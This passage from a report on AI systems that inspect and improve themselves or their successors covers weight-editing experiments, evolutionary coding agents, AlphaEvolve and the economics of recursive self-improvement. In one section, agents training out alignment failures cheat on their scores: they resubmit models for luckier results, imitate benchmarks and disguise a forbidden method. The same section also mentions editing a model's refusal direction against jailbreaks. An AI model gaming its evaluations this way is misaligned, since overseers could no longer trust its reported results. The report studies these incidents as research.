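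The model had reduced the noise enough for the rest of the network to work, but the new values in the damaged rows bear no resemblance to the originals. The repair improved more than the copy's mathematics. On six sets of questions about images, which the model had never used in its tests, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the undamaged model. The model had therefore removed a real fault rather than just tuning the copy to its practice problems.

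The fault was unusually easy to spot, though. Fan and colleagues had first tried noise 20 and 60 times as large as the usual weights, which did little or no harm. At 20 times, the largest weight would have been about 140 times the median. That is less of an outlier than the largest weight in one of the undamaged matrices, so the search that found the fault would have missed it. A fault acquired in training, such as a habit of ignoring base rates, might well consist entirely of weights of ordinary size, and the repair test gives no evidence that the model could find such a fault.

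### Edits to the intact model

Fan and colleagues also ran sessions without planted damage, in which the model received its own graded answers and looked for something to improve. In one session, 80.5 percent of its answers had reached a limit of 4,096 tokens, but 96 percent of the answers it finished were right. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop.

Its first edits, to late layers, made matters worse. It then averaged its hidden states in layer 8 over 20 answers that had finished and 20 that had not, and took the direction u from one average to the other. It weakened the layer's output along that direction by 5 percent:

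W′ = W − 0.05 u uᵀ W.

If u pointed along the first of two coordinates, and the layer would normally add (2, 3) to the hidden state, the edited layer would add (1.9, 3). On 490 new problems with eight answers each, the edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. An edit with no effect would produce a gain that large about 4 percent of the time.

In eight later sessions, the software tested the model's chosen edit on practice problems hidden from the model, which then decided whether to submit the edit. The model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five sessions. In three of those five, it had no edit it wanted to keep, and in two it withdrew its edit after the hidden test.

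| Session | Edit | Gain in the hidden test (points) | Gain on the 490 new problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large increase in a timing setting in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Change to the last layer along a measured direction | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | Small increase in the same timing setting in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The gain in session 1 could easily be chance, but the gains in the other two sessions are well beyond what chance would likely produce. The timing setting belongs to layers that keep a running summary of the text. According to the model, raising the setting makes older information fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often.

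Much of the improvement came from finishing more answers. The share of answers that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens fell from 33.6 percent before the edit from session 8 to 26.1 percent after it. The model probably improved more at stopping than at mathematics. A longer limit can have a similar effect, since the unedited model solved 18.8 percent of its starting problems with 4,096 tokens and 61.7 percent with 16,384. The edit is still useful because longer answers take more computation and the edit adds none.

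Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. That result depends on the order in which the sessions happened to run. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. If the sessions had run in reverse order, the model in use would have got worse twice. The eight sessions therefore do not amount to recursive self-improvement.

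### Whether the ability grows with size

Fan and colleagues gave smaller models of the same family the same two tasks, with the same tools.

| Model | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4B | Broke itself, then withdrew its edits | Named the wrong layer; copy stayed at 0% |
| 9B | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Named no matrix; copy stayed at 0% |
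| 27B | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | Copy rose from 0% to 33.0% |

The smaller models failed in different ways. When the 2B model worked on its own weights, nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model tested its edits 17 times, and the edited version never solved a problem. The model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 matrices and vectors, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model added random noise to its weights and tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so these tests could not have shown that it was damaging itself. While trying to repair the damaged copy, it printed the spread of the weights in a series of matrices. The spread in the damaged matrix was about eight times that in any other, but the model didn't remark on it.

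These are mistakes in programming and experimental method that the models would probably have made on any network, so they support the argument that insight depends on general skills. The 27B model had the largest network to search and was the only one to succeed, which is some evidence against the worry that more capable networks are harder to understand. But calculating one ratio for each matrix is hardly more difficult in a large network than in a small one, so the result may not extend to faults that require a detailed understanding of the network.

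The comparison by size also covers only one family of models, and each of the smaller models had only one complete session per task. Even the 27B model clearly improved itself in only two of the eight later sessions. If the 9B model had the same chance of success, a single session would still fail three times out of four. The 27B model's result on its own weights also comes from a session with a shorter answer limit, which left time for more tests. At the limit the smaller models had, the 27B model withdrew its edit. The repair task is a fairer comparison because all four models had the same limit.

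Experiments on other networks also suggest that more capable models are better editors. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested models on 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing, writing or compressing weights, or recognising that an edit was impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535, the smaller Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.466 and the still smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 0.402. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), four leading models wrote the effect of worked examples into the weights of weaker models. Under the strictest conditions, only the strongest model's edits worked about as well as ordinary training.

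Neither study asked a model to edit itself. Marasini and colleagues also conclude that leading agents cannot yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. This conclusion is in tension with the successes of Astra and the 27B model, although the tasks differ. The benchmark is a reason not to expect such repairs to work in general.

### What an agent adds to a script

A much simpler program might be able to make the same repairs. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, using Claude Opus 5.5 and four vision models, which classify images, outline objects or locate them with boxes. They planted faults of the kind that can arise when engineers move a model to a new system. For example, the new system might deliver an image's colours in the wrong order, or a conversion program might store the network's filters back to front.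 Claude could read the weights freely and run the vision model up to 50 times. Except in the first round, it did not know whether anything was wrong.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance each edit restored:

recovery = (edited score − faulty score) / (sound score − faulty score).

If a sound model scores 80, the faulty version 60 and the edited version 78, the edit has regained 18 of the 20 lost points, a recovery of 0.9. A recovery of 0.8 or more counted as a repair.

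In 183 runs, Claude repaired 123 of the 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones. With so few sound models, the true rate of needless edits could be as high as about 13 percent. Claude's success depended mainly on its diagnosis. It repaired 115 of the 124 models for which it correctly identified the fault and its location, and none of the 13 it misdiagnosed.

General knowledge about training helped with some of these diagnoses. One fault added 6 to the score an object detector gives to "background", the label for a region that contains no object. In two of three runs, Claude reasoned that the constants added to the scores should sum to about zero, because each training update raises the constant for the right answer by as much as it lowers the others combined, so a sum that starts near zero stays there. Claude found a sum of 6.03, all of it in the background entry, and subtracted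 it without needing any labelled images.

Claude also relied on records of a model's normal hidden states. Some vision models store the average and spread of these states during training, so Claude could look for the first layer where the current figures differed from the stored ones. All 12 faults that it missed altogether were in models that had no such record or had one that did not match the model. When Li and colleagues gave it a record for a model that lacked one, it missed none of 12 faults and repaired 8, compared with 4 missed and 4 repaired without the record. Such a record would help less with a fault acquired in training, because it would describe a model that already had the fault.

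Claude tended to stop looking once it had found one problem. In the 12 runs where a larger fault masked a smaller one, it never found the smaller one.

After the main rounds, Li and colleagues wrote a script that works through a fixed list of possible faults. They based it on what they knew about the faults and on Claude's solutions. They then compared the script with Claude on the models for outlining and locating objects, and later on five new kinds of fault.

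| Kind of fault | Repaired by Claude | Repaired by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds the authors knew when they wrote the script | 33 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Five unfamiliar kinds | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Neither Claude nor the script edited a sound model in this comparison. The script was sometimes better on the known kinds of fault. Because its list included "all the filters in this part are reversed", it found a set of six reversed filters that Claude had failed to locate in 36 runs of the detector.

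One of the unfamiliar faults reversed the sign of every weight in a filter. Claude noticed that the average input to the next step was the negative of the stored average, while the spread was unchanged, and a reversed sign explains both. Li and colleagues had expected Claude to repair only 9 to 12 of the 15 models. They point out that they chose the five faults knowing that the script did not cover them, and that a script with five more checks could repair them too. But someone would have to tell the script what to check, whereas Claude worked that out for itself. This is some evidence that breadth helps a model find faults, at least in networks other than its own.

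Claude might also have remembered these vision models, since their weights are public. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier study by Ahmed found that Claude relied partly on its familiarity with well-known datasets when reading weights. Li and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment on an unpublished model that they had trained further and rearranged internally. Claude repaired 8 of 9 faulty versions, so it had not simply recalled the original weights. It could still have used general knowledge of what such networks look like.

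A script could probably handle the fault that Fan and colleagues planted. Li and colleagues also overwrote a few rows of a matrix with noise, and a script that sets unusually large rows to zero recovered 94 to 100 percent of the lost score. In the damaged copy of the 27B model, the overwritten rows were more than 200 times as large as before, so such a script should find them easily. Li and colleagues do not claim that a script would reproduce the 27B model's result, because they tested vision models and a language model might respond differently to losing the same number of rows. They conclude only that someone should make the comparison.

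*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) argues more generally that many such edits don't need a language model. Yao's program contains no language model but applies much the same test and repair as the 27B model did. It compares the largest weight in each matrix with the median and limits the outliers. Yao reports that the program automatically chose the right repair in 83.3 percent of cases, against 33.3 percent for a 27B language model with the same tools. Yao wrote the program after Fan and colleagues had published their results, so it too benefited from hindsight. If a simple program can make the repair, the repair would have required little understanding of how the network works, although the 27B model did devise the test without being given it.

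### An agent that edits itself between tasks

Several of the same researchers then tried self-editing in an agent. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an open 27B model carried out household tasks, such as taking an alarm clock to a lamp, in a text-only environment. Between periods of work, called "days", the agent spent a "night" reading its own record and looking for ways to improve its weights.

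During the night that produced a lasting edit, the agent found that about 31 percent of its steps had achieved nothing because its reply hit a 512-token limit before it chose an action. It found a direction in its hidden states that separated concise replies from those that hit the limit, and used that direction to change one matrix in an early layer. It compared edited and unedited versions in 13 tests. The software then checked the final edit on 256 held-out tasks.

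| Measure, on tasks outside the agent's practice | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Steps without an action | 45.9% | 39.5% |

Each night started from the weights left by the previous night, so improvements could have accumulated, unlike in the eight mathematics sessions. But the agent kept only one edit in four nights, and later nights added nothing to it. Fan and colleagues call the process recursive by construction, but one successful edit isn't enough to tell whether an edited agent is better at editing itself, and nothing in the results suggests that it was.

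The smaller models failed again. The 2B model could not do the household tasks well enough to learn from them, and the 4B model found no edit that helped. The 9B model edited itself without testing the result, and the edit failed the final check. These failures add some support to the comparison by size, but much of the same team used the same model sizes and a similar procedure, so the experiment is not an independent replication.

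Each successful edit described here to an otherwise intact language model corrected a tendency to run on too long. According to Li and colleagues, Takehi and colleagues reported that editing had removed an obstacle but could not add an ability the model lacked. Correcting base-rate neglect might fall somewhere between removing an obstacle and adding an ability. If the network already contained the right rule but some tendency kept the model from using it, weakening that tendency could be enough. If no part of the network could combine the probabilities, the model would have to write that part itself. Astra has written complete networks, but only for much narrower tasks.

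### Why this is external self-study

In the repair test, the 27B model that read the weights and wrote the repair ran on undamaged weights, and its instructions stated this. The damaged copy produced broken text and could hardly have written a working program, let alone found its own fault. Fan and colleagues compare the model to a physician who falls ill and treats themself, but a surgeon operating on an identical twin would be a better comparison.

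The sessions on intact weights come closer to self-repair, because the model doing the editing itself tended to run on, which was the habit it was trying to remove. It still did not change while it worked, because its edits affected only the runs it requested. Someone would have to load the new weights before it could benefit from them.

None of these results requires introspection. The 27B model received its hidden states as numbers from a program, as Claude did with the hidden states of the vision models. It learned that it ran on too long from a file of graded answers that any reader could have understood. Astra removed a similar fault from a model it had no special connection with. Another system with the same skills, tools and files could presumably have made the 27B model's edits.

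A model might still have some advantage with its own weights, such as being better at guessing what its hidden states represent. To test this, researchers could take two equally capable models from different families and have each edit both networks, with the same tools and number of runs. If each model did better on its own network, a comparison with nearly identical models could show whether similarity alone explained the advantage. Fan and colleagues made no such comparison, so their results leave open whether a model can edit its own weights any better than an equally capable model from another family could.

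These results still count as evidence of insight despite the distinction, since external self-study and self-correction together are enough. A more serious limitation is that people gave the model access to its weights and supplied practice problems with correct answers, from which it could tell what counted as a fault. If the 27B model had written the answers itself, it might have preserved its own mistakes, like the agent with the faulty answer key.

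## AI systems that help to improve AI systems: records from laboratories

In the weight-editing experiments, a model looked for the cause of a fault before trying to remove it. AI laboratories can sometimes skip this search by having a program try many changes to an AI system, or to the code that trains it, and keep the changes that raise a score. If this works well enough, a system that thinks fast and knows many fields might improve AI systems, perhaps including itself, with very little insight.

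### Improvement by search

Suppose a program has 20 settings, each with ten options, only one of which is right. There are 10^20 combinations, far too many to try. But if the program's test score rises whenever one more setting is right, a searcher can change one setting at a time, run the test, and keep any change that raises the score. The scores show which options are right, so the searcher can get every setting right in at most 20 × 9 = 180 tests without knowing what any of them does.

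If the score rises only when all 20 settings are right, the same procedure is no better than guessing. The loop of proposing, testing and keeping changes therefore depends on a test that detects partial progress.

Sotala's method of altering copies at random is one version of this loop. Newer systems use a language model to propose the changes, and the model's breadth matters a great deal. If one random change in 10,000 helps, but one in 20 of the model's suggestions does, using the model takes 1/500 as many tests to find the same number of improvements. The model may suggest a change because its training data described a similar one, without any analysis of why the change would work here. Speed also helps, although testing a change often takes longer than proposing it.

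Some changes will score well only by luck, so researchers have to test the highest-scoring ones again, preferably on new problems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

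In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming problems, suggests a feature it lacks, and adds it to its own code. The software then tests the new version on ten problems, and on more if it does well. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a weak version may lead to a strong one. The ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark included two that had scored worse than their parents.

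Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also put other language models into the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, to see whether its new code would help those models.

| Benchmark | Language model in the agent | First agent | Best evolved agent |
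|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agents' changes were ordinary good engineering. One change let an agent view or replace part of a file, where before it had to handle the whole file. Another had it attempt each problem several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt. The code helps three different language models, so it can't depend on detailed knowledge of any one of them.

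The improved agents also seem to have been better at making improvements. When the first agent did all the rewriting, progress came early and then tapered off, and the final agents were worse than when improved agents did the rewriting. This is a small case of recursive self-improvement, though it took about two weeks of computing on SWE-bench, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

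The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 Polyglot problems that guided the search, but 30.7 percent of the whole benchmark. Picking the highest of many noisy scores would produce a gap like this. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The same language model powered the first and the best agent, so memorised solutions can't easily explain the rise from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but neither score reliably measures how well the agents repair software in general.

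An agent that rewrites its code to remove a weakness has corrected itself in the sense used here, because its code is one of its components. It also inspects itself to some extent, since it reads its own logs before proposing a change. But its code is ordinary Python that a programmer can follow. The weights, which contain most of the agent's knowledge, stayed fixed throughout, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. If an agent's language model neglected base rates, the agent could add an instruction to check them, but it could not change whatever in the weights caused the neglect.

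According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole branch of related agents is. This addresses a weak point in the original design, which assumes that an agent that scores well on coding problems will also produce good offspring.

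### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) used a similar loop on the code that trains its own models. Its system, AlphaEvolve, runs on Gemini language models and can improve almost any program whose results a computer can score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The language models then propose changes to the code, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. Only correct programs with high scores go into the database that the next proposals start from.

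AlphaEvolve has sped up *kernels*, short programs that each do a heavily used calculation on a chip. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made a kernel used for Gemini 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It also made an implementation of another common kernel, FlashAttention, up to 32.5 percent faster. Google DeepMind says such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google Cloud says a new rule for scheduling tasks in data centres recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

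Amdahl's law explains why the first of these gains shrank from 23 percent to 1 percent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 percent less time. Because this saved only 1 percent of total training time, the kernel must originally have taken up about 5 percent of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only about 5 percent.

AlphaEvolve's new kernel makes training Gemini slightly cheaper, but it does the same multiplication as the old one, so a model trained with it would learn much the same things. The kernel doesn't correct any fault in how Gemini reasons. If earlier Gemini models neglected base rates, the next one would too.

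People also supplied much of the understanding. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator for a kernel is simpler to design, since the program must give the right product and its running time can be measured.

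People can also learn from what a search finds. According to The Decoder, DeepMind says that people can easily read and understand the new scheduling rule. An engineer who studies it might learn why the old rule wasted capacity, but AlphaEvolve did not need that explanation to find the new one.

### Anthropic's figures for its own research

The best-known figures from 2026 come from Anthropic's measurements of its own models and staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a test in which Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

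Claude follows the same loop here of rewriting the code, timing it and trying again. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading 52 as the speed-up of a real training run. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. It shows a large gain in skill at a task with a fixed goal, but it doesn't separate the effect of better ideas from the effect of trying more of them.

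The same post says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

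Claude could also write a large share of the code without contributing much of the progress. For example, it might write the code for a thousand routine experiments while a person has the one idea that matters.

The results in these records reflect several advantages at once. In one project, agents based on Claude looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in about a week. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, ten times as many as the two researchers together if each worked 40 hours, so the comparison doesn't show that one agent is a faster or better researcher than one person. People also chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

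Some of the examples look more like diagnosis. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours instead of two or three days. The imaginary timetable program found its faulty rule in the same way. Claude didn't need to understand the whole system to identify the faulty part, which was in Anthropic's training software rather than in Claude itself.

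Anthropic also tested models' judgement about what to do next in a research session. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked several models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which had information about how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. This sample favoured the models because it included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

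### Ten faults with a score for each

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the experiment closest to removing faults from a model's behaviour. The experiment covered ten common failures, including deception, made-up claims and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights.

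The agents began with a survey of earlier research. Each then proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, and the five shared their results. The score came from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

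A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so they could not succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for. The methods they selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours and never saw a result, while the agents could revise their ideas repeatedly.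 The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck had more chance to inflate it.

The rules allowed the agents to change a model in any way they could program, so they could have studied its components, but they mostly changed its behaviour through training. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own answers from cases where it had not given in to the user. On power seeking, 95 percent trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Such training changes the weights without requiring anyone to know which ones caused the fault.

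The main exception was in their work on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Here the agents combined training with edits to the direction in the hidden states that makes a model refuse requests. This method relies on knowledge of a component, but people had discovered the direction in 2024, and the agents could read about it. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. This compares only single runs, but it suggests that knowing about other people's work helped the agents a good deal.

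The agents sometimes tried to raise the score without improving the model. Chen and colleagues found such cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised their use of a forbidden method. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the cheating shows how much the process depends on its tests.

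The tests also determine which faults the agents can work on. Chen and colleagues point out that an unknown or very rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to improve. For example, if nobody had noticed that a model neglects base rates, the agents would have no benchmark for that fault and would leave it alone. Once someone wrote one, the agents could probably reduce the fault by training the model on worked examples, but people would have done the most important part of the self-inspection by noticing the fault.

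### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

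They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without help, including large literature reviews, broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents failed at choosing what to do. They started with reasonable ideas but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

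Neither agent used even half of its budget for running Claude, so extra speed or more copies would not have helped much unless the agents had also changed how they worked. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have questioned the design of the research. The reviewers therefore found faults that the agents mostly did not correct, though these faults were in a paper and not in the agents' own components.

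The evidence is limited to two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias alone does not easily explain the low scores, though, because both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting them. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

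Both sets of agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the model can't explain why the first set did so well and the second so badly. The tasks differed in several ways, but the difference in feedback fits the results particularly well. The agents that worked on the ten failures got a score about every half hour that showed whether they had improved, while those with an open question had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and whether they were getting closer. Speed and breadth substituted fairly well for understanding when someone else supplied the test, but poorly when the agent had to work out what to test.

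Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that can only work to raise a score could still do most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much leading AI development depends on open-ended research.

### Whether the improvements feed on themselves

AI systems can speed up AI research without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would continue to speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power for training stopped growing. In their simplest usable version, this happens if

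r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 percent. An algorithm is more efficient if it trains a model of a given ability with less computing power. The second factor, e, is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one point on Epoch AI's capability index. The third, c, is the number of points that models gain from a proportional improvement in efficiency.

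From past data, Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1 and c about 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 only if e is more than about 0.15, which means that each extra point must make research at least 15 percent more productive. To estimate the current value, they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. (At 15 percent per point, the total gain would have been more than ninefold.)

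On these figures, a model that is one point better raises research productivity by 9 percent, which eventually adds about 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.6 points. Those 0.6 points lead to another 0.36, and so on, until the original point has grown to about 2.5. AI's help with research therefore multiplies progress from other sources, but the gains shrink with each round unless people keep adding chips, researchers or data.

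The estimate is rough. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and a lower one would put the current value further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also don't know how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, which would affect the result.

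Even a process that passed the threshold might not stay above it. If AI speeds up one part of training and not another, the slower part limits the overall gain, as it did when the faster Gemini kernel saved only 1 percent of training time. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect these limits to produce "growth spurts" that stop when the easy improvements run out.

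They also separate the abilities that help with AI research from those that matter in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the first kind, so AI systems could rapidly become better at improving algorithms while improving much more slowly at medicine or law. Recursive self-improvement therefore does not require a system that is broad in this report's sense of matching specialists in every field, although it does seem to require several skills within AI research.

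### Whether improving a successor is self-correction

Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which one commercial model helped to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual training against the ten failures. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. With the best one, which used only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The 65 percent may be somewhat too high, because Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to guide its search.

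Sonnet 5 corrected Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 5's own weights did not change. If it tended to agree with mistaken users before the experiment, it still did afterwards.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the improving system as the AI models used for research together with the processes that generate, train, evaluate and deploy their successors. One could argue that this whole system is the agent, so replacing a model with a successor that lacks the old fault counts as self-correction. This is a sensible way to study how fast AI improves, but the system currently includes the people who choose the goals, write many of the tests and decide which model to release, so some of its insight is theirs.

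Without those people, a model that neglects base rates could still produce a successor that doesn't if it used a sound test, perhaps without ever detecting the fault in itself. But if it had to write the test alone, it could mark wrong answers as correct and train its successor to repeat them. Each generation might then be faster and broader than the last and still estimate a 95 percent chance of illness where the right answer is 2 percent.

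An experiment could measure how much inspecting components adds to this kind of search. Researchers could give two groups of identical agents a copy of their own model with the same known fault, the same benchmarks and the same limit on the number of tests. Only one group would have tools for reading the copy's weights and hidden states. If that group removed the fault with far fewer tests, or removed it from kinds of problems that the benchmarks did not cover, then inspection would have added something beyond speed and breadth. The records from Google and Anthropic contain no such comparison, because the companies were trying to improve their systems and had little reason to withhold useful tools from half of their agents.
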